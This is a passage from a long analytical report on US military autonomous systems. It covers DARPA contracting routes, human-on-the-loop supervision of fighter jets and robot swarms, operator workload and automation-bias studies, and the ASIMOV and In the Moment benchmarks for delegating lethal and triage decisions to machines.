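| OT for a prototype | A prototype that the government may later acquire | Mostly negotiation | The agreement has to specify what passes down |

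Peraton's award was a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract. The government pays allowable costs up to a limit, plus a fee that doesn't rise if the work costs more. This suits research whose cost nobody can predict. Contractors must include some standard defence clauses in their subcontracts, such as the one on protecting sensitive technical information when a subcontract involves it. Complying with all the standard clauses doesn't ensure that a contractor builds a console soldiers can use.

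An other transaction (OT) agreement gives DARPA and the performer more freedom, partly to attract companies that avoid ordinary defence contracts. DARPA summarised the rule in its 2023 Information Innovation Office call as requiring a team to include a "non-traditional participant" or pay one-third of the project's costs. It defined such a participant as an organisation with less than $50 million in defence contracts in the previous year. The statute also provides other ways to qualify, including one for teams made up of small businesses.

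On a $3 million search drone project, a large aircraft company could meet the condition by contributing $1 million or by bringing in a small partner. It might choose a console maker, which would be good for operators, but a battery maker would also qualify.

OTs can make an oversight requirement stronger than it would be in an ordinary contract. A LINC proposer that wanted an OT had to list milestones, each with a test for completion, a due date and a payment. For the search drones, DARPA could hold back $300,000 until soldiers had halted them within two seconds. OTs also make omissions easier, because they have fewer standard terms to cover anything the negotiators forget. LINC's milestones were to relate, at a minimum, to the programme's technical metrics, so an oversight requirement missing from the metrics could easily be missing from the payment milestones too.

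### From a prototype to production

As in the Tactical Technology Office's call, a completed OT prototype can lead to a production award if the original agreement provided for one. The government can make that award without another competition if it chose the original participants competitively. DARPA's 2023 call cites 10 U.S.C. 4022(f) as the legal authority, while the LINC and ANSR announcements give different section numbers.

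This spares a successful company from competing twice for the same work, and soldiers may get the equipment sooner. It also removes a point at which the government would have written new requirements and compared the prototype's controls with a competitor's.

Another weak point is that the announcement requires the performer to complete the project "as modified", meaning with any changes the parties have made since signing. Suppose the halting test with soldiers falls six months behind because the review board needs more information, and DARPA and the company agree to remove that milestone and spend the $300,000 on more flights. The company then qualifies for production by completing the remaining work, although nobody has shown that a soldier can stop the drone in time.

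If the drone has become a weapon that needs senior review, officials could still notice that the evidence is missing before fielding it. An exempt weapon, or an unarmed drone that finds targets for other weapons, would not get that review. A programme manager who wanted to keep the requirement could make the soldiers' test an explicit condition of any production award.

### Project Agincourt

The Defense Department has been trying to shorten the later part of this route since September 2026, when Secretary Hegseth created Project Agincourt in a memorandum dated the 30th. National Law Review reports that a small Pentagon office for uncrewed systems, under Owen West and Max Strasiser, will recommend how to divide investment among autonomous systems and will develop a new way to buy them. The military services are expected to keep most of the procurement money.

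The project is supposed to lead to a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. The president can establish the command and then notify Congress, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander. Some of the budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill proposes a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line.

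In a 19 October letter reported by MeriTalk, West and Strasiser wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems expand and which lose support. Military operators would work directly with the companies developing the systems. This could improve oversight, since a soldier who has used a confusing console for a week can describe its faults to the people able to fix them. Many DARPA teams would benefit from getting such feedback earlier.

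Judging drones by their performance in combat is risky because combat quickly shows range, reliability and hits but gives much poorer evidence about mistaken attacks. A unit may never learn that the truck it destroyed belonged to a farmer. A drone that attacks without waiting for an operator may also appear to perform better because it attacks more often.

Independent testing could correct for this, but the planned organisation may make testing less separate from use. According to National Law Review, Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare is the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment, and the Senate plan would give the new command authority over operational tests. This wouldn't be entirely new, since the services already test many of their own weapons, but a commander who needs drones soon has less reason than an outside evaluator to delay them over a bad result.

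Exercises could supply some of the evidence that combat does not, if organisers included civilian trucks and counted how many false reports soldiers accepted. The October letter gave no start date for operational testing. The Army already wants to speed up fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and "autonomous fires", such as artillery and missile systems, by fiscal year 2028, which starts on the deadline for the new command.

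## What happens when people supervise a running system

Putting a human on the loop works only if the operator notices a mistake in time and is willing to overrule the machine. DARPA has tried this with a fighter jet and with swarms of around a hundred small robots. Other researchers have measured how readily people change their minds when a machine gives them bad advice.

### A fighter jet with safety pilots

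DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme set out to automate dogfights, in which aircraft fight within sight of each other. DARPA (2019) expected dogfights to be rare in future wars, but chose them because new fighter pilots build skill and trust by practising them, and it wanted pilots to learn to trust software the same way. Pilots would eventually become "mission battle commanders", directing uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit while those aircraft flew themselves. The original call for proposals, DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution (ACE)*, set out a plan to reach this goal using progressively more realistic aircraft.

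According to DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution*, the programme will develop methods to measure, calibrate, increase and predict pilots' trust in the software. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the software is. Suppose the software handles 95 of 100 manoeuvres safely. A pilot who takes over in 50 of them trusts it too little, and one who never takes over trusts it too much. A pilot who takes over five times has about the right level of trust, but could still take over during safe manoeuvres and miss the unsafe ones. A useful measure therefore has to record when pilots intervene as well as how often.

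Calibrating pilots' trust can also conflict with increasing it. Increasing trust makes sense only if pilots trust the software less than its performance warrants. If tests show that the software is worse than they think, calibration means lowering their trust.

SoarTech, which works on autonomy and operator interfaces, won a contract for the trust research, with partners including the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. Pilots' behaviour is usually better evidence of how far they trust the software than what they tell researchers. For example, a pilot who is supposed to be directing other aircraft but keeps looking up to check the flying probably doesn't trust the software much. DARPA planned to run this work in parallel with the software development, whereas LINC's operator research was to start 18 months later.

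DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution (ACE) Full-Scale Aircraft TA-4* (2022) sought a company to convert existing F-16 fighters into "human-on-the-loop, safety-sandboxed" test aircraft, with safety limits to confine the experimental software. It gave the main purpose as research on autonomous manoeuvring and trust. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA to outfit F-16D jet fighter with artificial intelligence (AI)* blurred the distinction between the loop terms by describing the planned aircraft as "human-in-the-loop", though a jet that had to wait for human consent to each turn would lose almost any dogfight.

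DARPA received four proposals, according to HigherGov. Lockheed Martin won a contract worth $11.7 million before options, according to Defense Daily. The contract also covered the means of supervision, because the aircraft had to work with the other performers' human-machine interfaces as well as their algorithms.

Software first fought a human pilot in real airspace in 2023, according to Shephard Media's *BAE Systems wins $4 million in DARPA cash for AI programme*. It controlled the X-62A, a modified F-16, against an ordinary F-16 flown by a person. DARPA's *ACE program achieves world first for AI in aerospace* (2024) describes these tests as the first of their kind in the air. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over from the software.

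The flights showed that software could fly a real fighter in close combat manoeuvres against a human opponent. They are much weaker evidence about supervision in a war. A safety pilot watches one aircraft, feels it move, and may die if it hits something. A battle commander would fly one aircraft while supervising several others through only a screen and a radio link. Even if safety pilots went through a hundred flights without touching the controls, this would mainly be evidence about the software. It wouldn't show whether the pilots could catch a mistake, because the software might not have made any.

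A later DARPA programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), extends the work to several aircraft fighting beyond visual range. DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022) reports that DARPA planned to demonstrate the technology on F-16s with a human on the loop and then transfer it to drones. According to DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements*, experts give the algorithms feedback during development. Once the software moves to a drone, the supervisor is no longer aboard and may be responsible for more than one aircraft.

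### How many requests one person can answer

Suppose an operator supervises N search drones. Each sends r requests per second, and the operator needs s seconds to answer one. The operator's load, which is the fraction of their time that the answers would take, is:

load = N × r × s

If a hundred drones each send one operator a request every ten minutes, and each request takes 20 seconds to answer, the operator receives 600 requests an hour but can answer at most 180. The load is 100 × 1/600 × 20, or about 3.3 times what one operator can handle, so the operator cannot consent to every request.

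A load just below 1 doesn't work well either, because requests sometimes arrive close together and the operator has almost no spare time to clear the backlog. If requests arrive at random and every answer takes exactly s = 20 seconds, the average wait before the operator turns to a request is load × s ÷ (2 × (1 − load)), a standard result in queueing theory.

| Drones | Requests per hour | Load | Average wait |
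|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 0.33 | 5 seconds |
| 21 | 126 | 0.70 | 23 seconds |
| 28 | 168 | 0.93 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| 100 | 600 | 3.33 | Keeps growing |

A load of 0.7 is a reasonable limit under these assumptions, so one person can serve 21 drones. Adding seven more makes the average wait six times as long.

When requests exceed what the operator can review, the effect depends on whether the human is in the loop or on the loop. With a human in the loop, at least 420 of the hundred drones' 600 hourly requests go unanswered, and the drones that sent them wait. With a human on the loop, those actions go ahead without review. A commander might prefer this arrangement because the swarm keeps moving, but the operator reviews at most 30% of its actions.

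To supervise all hundred drones at a load of 0.7, the operator would have to answer each request in 4.2 seconds, or each drone could ask only once every 48 minutes. Designers can also let one answer cover many drones. If the hundred drones work in ten groups and each group asks once every ten minutes, the load falls to 0.33. An operator can sensibly tell ten drones at once to search the north side of a valley, but approving ten attacks at once is much harder to justify because each possible truck may need to be checked separately.

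### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme sent swarms of ground robots and small drones through mock towns at military training sites. Earlier research suggested that one person would struggle to command such a swarm. Julie Adams, a roboticist at Oregon State University, told IEEE Spectrum that in those studies the operator's workload rose with the number of ground robots, and overall performance often fell.

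In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answered with an emphatic yes. They studied one of OFFSET's two main teams during the last field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The swarm commander, in a closed room, wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town with symbols for the robots. The commander could order a tactic, such as surveying a building, and let the software choose suitable robots nearby and plan their routes. In engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024), Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play and making minor adjustments.

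The team also did much of the planning in advance by writing mission plans, testing them in simulation, and dividing them into phases that the commander started with a signal. When distinguished visitors came to watch, the opening plan needed only eight tactics to send out a swarm of 91 real robots. As with the ten groups of search drones, one decision covered many machines.

To measure workload, the researchers recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds an algorithm combined the measurements into a score, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable scores indicated overload, which is 3.1%, although the paper gives 3.2%.

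This result is impressive in such conditions, but the study had only two commanders. Both had helped to develop the system since 2017 and normally used its interface for three to eight hours a week. Four of the 12 shifts took place in a hotel conference room and used only simulated robots. Two later shifts used 31 and 27 robots, and the two commanders shared the work in the largest shift. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and relayed messages.

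The researchers also couldn't measure visual workload because an eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so they used an average value from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. Adams and colleagues expected visual work to be a major part of commanding the swarm, so the score may have missed much of the strain when the display became crowded.

The overload rate also rose well above its 3.1% average at times. On the visitors' day, 16% of the scores in the first 35 minutes were overloads, because the commander was trying to keep as many robots moving as possible. The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, while the communications network was failing. Supervision is most valuable at times like these, when the machines are not behaving as planned.

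Later in that shift, the commander launched the swarm in strong wind while the display was not receiving the robots' positions. Almost immediately, drones of one older model began falling from the sky. The commander was on the loop throughout but couldn't issue orders, including a recall, until the data returned. The commander began recalling the remaining drones of that model six minutes after the launch.

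The other commander recalled giving orders when the displayed positions were at least half a minute out of date, and said, "We were flying blind." A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 300 metres in half a minute.

Both commanders found it hard to choose robots individually, which they had to do when they couldn't rely on the software's choice, for example because it mixed real robots with simulated ones. One described feeling "red lined" when this went on for long. A single decision then no longer covers many machines, and the workload moves back towards what the formula predicts for each machine separately.

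The exercise also left out the search drone's main difficulty, telling a truck from something that looks like one. Printed square codes stood in for hostile people, bombs and civilians, and the robots looked up each code in a table. Adams and colleagues accept that a system with more false identifications might increase the commander's workload. They measured workload and described how the missions progressed, but did not score whether the commanders' decisions were right. The study therefore supports the claim that a trained person can direct a large swarm's movements, but not the claim that one person can check a hundred robots' judgments about what to attack.

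### When the machine's advice is wrong

An operator with enough time may still accept a bad recommendation because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. This bias can lead to an error of commission, such as approving the search drone's report of a truck that is really a haystack, or an error of omission, such as missing a real truck because the drone didn't report it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice because it came from a machine.

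Relying too heavily on automation and rejecting its output have both had deadly results in air defence. In 2003, failures in the tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) also blames an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) presents case studies of air defence, Tesla's driver-assistance system and airliners, and concludes that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users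 to make obvious errors.

Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

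People changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that it was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. On this evidence, a brief introduction to AI could make an operator more likely to follow its advice than no introduction.

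Changing an answer can be reasonable, though. Participants got only 2.65 of five practice rounds right on average, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser who had supposedly been tested extensively. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence of who relies on advice than of who relies on it too much.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university.

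| | Civilians, 2022 | Cadets, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Answers changed after advice, summary statistics | 23% | 14% |
| Answers changed, comparison by type of advice | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| The same, adviser described as extensively tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| The same, adviser described as still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The cadets changed their answers much less often than the civilians in both of the paper's sets of switching rates, although the two sets differ by a factor of about two. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. Kahn and colleagues found the cadets less prone to such errors and suggest that military education, including training in AI, may be part of the reason.

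The cadets were also much better at the task before getting advice, so they had less reason to change their minds. Nearly three-quarters were men, compared with 43% of the civilians, and the surveys were three years apart, while AI tools became far more common in between. The comparison can't separate the effect of training from these differences. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the study, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now", though he thought it showed what training could achieve.

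The cadets paid attention to how thoroughly the adviser had reportedly been tested, but the civilians hardly did. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of good calibration. In the experiment, however, an adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right, because the researchers randomised the correctness of the advice separately. Soldiers who trust a "tested" label are well calibrated only if the testing was good, so independent evaluation affects how operators behave as well as whether a drone passes.

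Both experiments probably make the operator's task look easier than it is in one respect, because about half the advice was wrong and people were regularly reminded to be careful. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. A soldier whose drone has been right 200 times in a row may well stop checking its reports.

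### Whether supervision becomes nominal

Supervision is nominal when a person approves each action but the machine would have done much the same without them. Critics of military AI fear that time pressure will make supervision nominal, and the evidence on workload and bias gives them some support. An operator keeping up with a hundred drones has 4.2 seconds for each request, less than participants had in the hardest rounds of the aircraft experiment. With so little time, agreeing with the machine is the easiest way to stay on schedule. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI comes from this kind of over-reliance rather than from autonomous capabilities.

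Armies are already processing targets much faster. Kahn and colleagues describe an American corps that used Maven Smart System, software that combines data and helps identify targets. Using 20 people, the corps performed comparably to a targeting cell in the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the war with Iran, the system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. This speed doesn't prove that supervision was nominal, because if the software mostly took over copying and sorting reports, commanders could have had as much time to think about each target as before. To judge the supervision, one would need to know how often they rejected recommendations and whether they rejected the right ones.

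Defenders of highly automated weapons reply that people can exercise judgment earlier, when they plan and authorise a mission. OFFSET partly supports this argument. Its commanders could manage so many robots partly because the team had planned most of the mission before launch, when overload was not a concern.

The dispute over Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected combatants, shows how people can exercise judgment before individual strikes are considered. Early reports said that operators had seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues consider this probably incorrect, and say that the system's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. On that account, people made the important decision for a whole class of targets at once. If a commander accepts any identification with at least 90% confidence, and the software's estimates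 are accurate, up to 100 of every 1,000 targets could be wrong. The decision to accept that confidence level deserves at least as much scrutiny as an individual strike.

Earlier judgment also becomes less reliable as time passes. Suppose a commander confirms that a valley contains only enemy vehicles, but civilian vehicles enter it at random about once every five hours. The chance that at least one arrives is 18% during a one-hour mission and about 3% during a ten-minute mission. The time and area limits in Directive 3000.09 are useful partly for this reason, and a short authorisation that the commander must renew is much safer than a long one.

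A plan can't settle everything in advance, however short the mission. The commander can learn beforehand how often the drone mistakes tractors for trucks, but not whether a particular shape on the road is a tractor. OFFSET's plans were also hard to revise during a mission. One commander said there was no real way to change a plan's structure as new threats appeared, so the commanders issued new tactics themselves, which increased their workload.

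The reply is therefore right that oversight doesn't have to mean approving each attack. But if a plan for the search drones depends on the operator to catch exceptions, the people approving it need evidence that the operator can do so with that number of drones. If a commander launches a hundred armed drones for an hour and counts on the operator to spot the school bus, the operator may miss it, because they can look at only three in ten requests.

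## Measuring whether a decision may be delegated to a machine

If an operator can check only three in ten of a drone swarm's requests, the commander could send fewer drones or delegate, giving the drones the authority to decide some of the questions themselves. Being able to stop a machine doesn't justify delegating to it. A surgeon who can switch off a triage program at any moment may still have no good reason to let it rank wounded soldiers.

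Two DARPA programmes try to measure when a machine is ready for decision-making authority. Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) develops tests of how ethically autonomous weapons make decisions. In the Moment (ITM) studies whether people will delegate difficult medical decisions to software that decides as they would.

### ASIMOV and its readiness levels

DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) called for benchmarks to measure the ethical difficulty of a military situation and the readiness of an autonomous system to act in it. DARPA mostly used "ethical" to mean consistent with doctrine, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. It chose autonomous weapons as the first subject because it expected them to be the hardest, but it funded only the tests, not any weapon.

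The scale is modelled on the technology readiness level, which dates from the 1970s and describes how close an invention is to use. An autonomous weapon would receive a similar level for each of the department's five AI ethical principles, although DARPA did not expect anyone to complete the scale during the programme. An armed search drone, for example, might reach level 8 for "equitable" and level 3 for "governable". Reporting the levels separately is sensible because a missing stop function would be hard to see in an average with four good results.

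To produce a level, a performer breaks each principle into attributes, then behaviours, and finally "observables", which a tester can record. "Responsible", for instance, becomes exercising care. For the drone, care could mean consulting the list of places it may not strike, estimating the harm to bystanders and checking for a better alternative before attacking.

Choices made in the breakdown can change the result. DARPA's example places the ability to deactivate a misbehaving system under "reliable", whereas the department's principles place it under "governable". Under DARPA's example, a drone that nobody could switch off would be marked down for reliability but might keep a good level for governability.

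A tester who sees only the final decision can't judge the reasoning behind it. For example, a drone may spare a tractor because it recognised a tractor or because its camera failed. DARPA therefore asked performers to define "test ports", points where a tester can read the software's intermediate results, and limited the trials to software that the government could inspect. A weapon whose maker keeps its model secret would be hard to score this way, as would a single neural network that turns images directly into commands.

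Performers generate the situations in simulation and make them progressively harder. They begin with tasks such as recognising particular combatants, then add more objects, weaker communications, changed rules of engagement and enemy deception. In the second year they add civilians close to the target and perfidy, which is pretending to have legal protection in order to attack. For the search drone, they might start with a truck on an empty road, then put a bus beside it, and end with a truck whose red cross may be false.

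DARPA set three measures of success, which apply to the benchmark and not to any weapon.

| Measure | What it counts | First-year target | Second-year target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of situations that the benchmark can score | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of trials in which it returns the correct level | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | All the inputs, divided by the fewest that still work | None | Left open in 2024 |

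The announcement gives the second measure two meanings. Its definition counts correct levels, but its worked example counts similar situations that receive the same level, so 30 matching results out of 50 give 60%. A benchmark that put every drone at level 5 would be perfectly repeatable by the example's count, even if that level were wrong. Counting correct levels is the useful version, but it requires knowing the correct level, and the announcement gives no method for establishing it.

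DARPA also wanted to score a weapon's ethical reasoning separately from its technical performance, such as how well it recognises objects. Separate scores help engineers locate a fault. But a drone could reason correctly and still hit a farmer's tractor that it had mistaken for a truck, so a commander deciding whether to delegate would need both scores.

### Who is writing the tests

DARPA (2024) announced seven ASIMOV contracts in December 2024, each for a different approach. ExecutiveGov (2024) lists the winners as CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024) puts CoVar's contract at $8 million, and Kitware (2024) puts its own at $3.9 million. Saab leads its team jointly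 with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the University of New South Wales works with Arizona State University, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025).

Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab all belong to groups that make weapons. They know how such systems work, but they would also gain from a benchmark that suited their products. DARPA's main protection against this is a separate government team, which supplies some of the situations and evaluates each benchmark. A panel of outside programmers also receives interim versions at least twice a year to look for faults.

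The programme has two 12-month phases, so contracts that began in late 2024 would finish around the end of 2026 if DARPA continued them into the second phase. Performers need DARPA's permission to publish results, because the agency expected the research to reveal how military systems perform. Some secrecy may be unavoidable, but few outsiders who can't examine the test will be persuaded by a score meant to justify handing over decisions about killing.

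### In the Moment and decisions without a right answer

DARPA's *In the Moment* (ITM, 2022) concerned "human-off-the-loop" decisions, which a machine makes without anyone approving or watching each one. DARPA excluded designs that needed a person in or on the loop to make the difficult decisions. The first subject was triage, the sorting of casualties when there isn't enough help for all of them.

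Two excellent surgeons could disagree about which of two wounded soldiers should get the only unit of blood if one is more badly hurt and the other is more likely to live if treated. A tester can't mark either choice wrong, so the usual method of testing software against an answer key fails. DARPA's alternative was to measure how closely the software resembles people whom others already trust with such decisions.

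The programme divides this work into four technical areas. I-Connect007's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* names the teams for the first three, and DARPA named the fourth in 2023.

| Technical area | Work | Performers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify the attributes that shape people's decisions, and score how similar two decision-makers are | Raytheon BBN, SoarTech |
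| 2 | Build algorithms that can take on those attributes | Kitware, Parallax |
| 3 | Evaluate the first two areas | CACI |
| 4 | Policy, practice and ethics | A University of Maryland laboratory, the Institute for Defense Analyses |

An attribute is a tendency such as avoiding risk or favouring one's own unit. Researchers measure it with forced-choice questions called probes. Each question in a set of ten might present a choice between a badly hurt stranger and a less badly hurt member of the commander's unit. A commander who chooses the unit member twice scores 0.2 for favouring the unit, and software that does so three times scores 0.3. DARPA let the performers choose the formula for comparing the two scores and suggested, but did not require, a scale from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (full alignment). A very simple formula would subtract the difference between the scores from 1, giving 0.9.

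A score of 0.9 is possible even if the commander and the software disagree on half of the ten questions. This would happen if the commander favoured the unit only in the first two questions and the software only in the next three. DARPA partly anticipated this problem. It required algorithms to show the same attributes as the trusted people in the same contexts, and suggested checking this with questions the developers had not used.

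In the first phase, the software had to resemble a group of trusted experts, which DARPA thought might have only three to five members. DARPA did not expect the experts to agree, so the target was the largest cluster of similar people among them. In the second phase, the target was one person.

The algorithms are largely language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, and their alignment can be changed simply by changing their instructions. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a tool that loads a matching prompt when a user picks an attribute. Its triage questions come from *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), which labels each possible answer as high or low on attributes such as fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert". With such a tool, a hospital could change the software's priorities in seconds. If nobody controlled who could do so, test results from one setting would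 be weak evidence about the setting in use.

### What the experiments found

The programme's hypothesis is that people will delegate more readily to software that decides as they do. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) tested part of it on 263 civilians with no medical training. Participants chose whom to treat in four scenarios. They then saw a supposed AI make the same or the opposite kind of choice in a similar scenario, and rated how much they trusted it. The odds of a higher rating were 1.87 times as high when the AI's choice agreed with the participant's.

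Smith and colleagues' statistics don't support their further conclusion that explanations helped most when participants already agreed with the AI. None of the relevant differences was statistically significant, and the estimated benefit was larger among participants who disagreed. Removing explanations, compared with putting them behind a button, cut the estimated odds of a higher trust rating by about 36% among those who disagreed with the AI and about 10% among those who agreed. The study measured only ratings of trust and did not give participants a decision to delegate.

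A later experiment used a much more suitable group. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. The researchers measured four attributes:

- putting patients who were not to blame for the situation first;
- putting members of one's own unit first;
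- protecting oneself from danger;
- searching for more casualties instead of staying with the current ones.

Participants then saw decisions by software that resembled them closely, software that resembled them little, and a baseline program that didn't use their attributes. When forced to choose between the aligned program and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. This matches the second-phase target in DARPA's table of metrics, though the accompanying text gives 80%. The same measurements predicted the order in which people treated casualties in a less restricted virtual-reality exercise, so the attributes appear to describe more than how people answer questionnaires.

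Alignment correlated more weakly with trust, at 0.22 when the researchers varied one attribute and 0.23 when they varied several, so it accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. DARPA had described 0.25 to 0.4 as a medium correlation for this kind of measure, although its targets used a slightly different statistic. The listed researchers include staff of BBN and Kitware, whose methods were being tested.

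The 85% is a good result for alignment, but it compares two programs and doesn't show how many medics would have delegated to either one if they could have kept the decision. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) gave people that choice in 392 trials outside ITM. They checked the AI's work in 59% of the trials, rejected its help in 29% and delegated fully in 12%. Even when they rated their trust as high, they kept control in 172 of 217 trials, so high trust was a poor predictor of whether they would delegate. The participants were not military medics, so the percentages may not carry over, but ITM's forced choice left out the option these people chose most often, which was to keep control.

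DARPA treats the question as open. Two years into the programme, it wrote in its *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), "We need to understand what to align to", and invited small businesses to find attributes that predict trust.

### Advisers on ethics, law and society

DARPA attaches advisers on ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) to both programmes. In ITM they belong to the fourth technical area. They tell the other teams which characteristics of decision-makers matter in the department's policy, suggest rules of engagement for the tests, and lead a process for examining the ethical effects of design choices during development. They also draft a certification model, which sets out what an official should check before approving a triage algorithm and how to check it.

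The certification model could be the advisers' most important product, because it could require evidence that the programme's own metrics omit, such as results from a test in which medics are free to keep the decision. The advisers can't add that test to the programme, since only DARPA may change the metrics. They can't turn ITM into research on software that supports a human decision either, because the announcement excludes such research. They must also recommend how the department should update its policy to make the best use of the technology, which is awkward for anyone who comes to doubt that it should be used.

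ASIMOV's ELSI group works under a separate contract and comments on the simulated situations, on how performers break down military values, and on the ethical performance of the software under test. DARPA promised to review this advice but did not commit to following it. The group has more influence over the definition of compactness, because DARPA's table of metrics requires the agency, the ELSI group and operators to agree on it. A performer makes a benchmark compact by dropping inputs, and might drop the check for a less harmful alternative because it seldom changes the score. Advisers who insisted on keeping that check would affect every later use of the benchmark.

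Neither group has a veto. A review board can forbid an experiment to protect the soldiers in it, whereas an ELSI adviser who thinks a weapon benchmark is misleading can only try to persuade the programme manager. Advice can still work well if it arrives early, when following it takes little work, but it will probably have less influence once a performer has spent a year on a design.

### From a good score to a delegated decision

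Neither programme claims that a high score settles whether to delegate. An official who relied on one would nevertheless need an argument like this:

1. The benchmark covers the situations that the machine will meet.
2. A good score in those situations means that the machine decides as it should.
3. This machine has a good score.
4. Someone can answer for its decisions after handing them over.
5. If all this is true, the machine may have the decision.

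The third premise can be checked by running the test. The first is doubtful even for a benchmark that meets ASIMOV's final target, which is to score 950 of 1,000 situations. If the armed drone decides acceptably in 98% of those 950, it has made 931 acceptable decisions, and nobody knows how many of its decisions in the other 50 were acceptable. Its true rate over all 1,000 could be from 93.1% to 98.1%. The lower end is worrying because the situations that a benchmark can't score are likely to be the strange ones, in which machines tend to do badly.

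ASIMOV's approach is to generate very large numbers of situations, let government testers and advisers add their own, and compare the simulation with data from the field. This is much better than a fixed list, but it still varies only what somebody thought to include, and an enemy will look for what was left out. ITM has a narrower gap. Its main tests give the software a description of each casualty, so a good score applies only when the machine already knows who is hurt and how badly. DARPA planned separate experiments with incomplete information, which would be at least as relevant to a medic working in the dark.

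The programmes take nearly opposite positions on the second premise. ASIMOV needs correct levels, so it needs some authority on what is correct. Law and rules of engagement provide part of that authority, since a drone that attacks a marked hospital for no lawful reason has plainly failed. They don't determine how many bystander deaths destroying a particular truck would justify, and reasonable officers will disagree. ITM accepts that experts disagree and doesn't try to find the right answer. If three of five surgeons would treat the worst injury first and two would treat the patient most likely to survive, its first-phase software follows the majority.

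Following the larger cluster doesn't make the other two surgeons wrong, so a high score shows only resemblance. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers receive treatment. Software that copied a commander's preference for his own unit could score close to 1 and still break that rule. ITM addresses this problem fairly well by using attributes that people can understand. A hospital that measures favouritism can see it and choose a lower setting, whereas the same bias in a human surgeon might go unnoticed for years. But somebody still has to decide what the setting should be, and the alignment score can't settle that.

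Responsibility is the hardest premise for a benchmark to support. DARPA gives the example of a colonel in charge of a field hospital, who "would likely be held responsible" for the decisions of any autonomous system there. It proposes aligning the software with that colonel through questions before deployment. This approach has some merit, because it is fairer to hold people responsible for decisions that follow their own considered priorities than for those of a stranger's program, and commanders also answer for subordinates they don't watch.

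A subordinate, however, can be asked for reasons, can say that a case is beyond them, and bears some of the blame. The software's answers to a few hundred questions give the colonel none of this. The colonel would be responsible for a choice that nobody made at the time, about patients who may not have resembled those in the questions. DARPA's definition of trust, which comes from management research, raises another difficulty because it describes a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. In triage the wounded are the ones who are vulnerable, and the colonel's willingness to accept the risk doesn't mean that they accept it.

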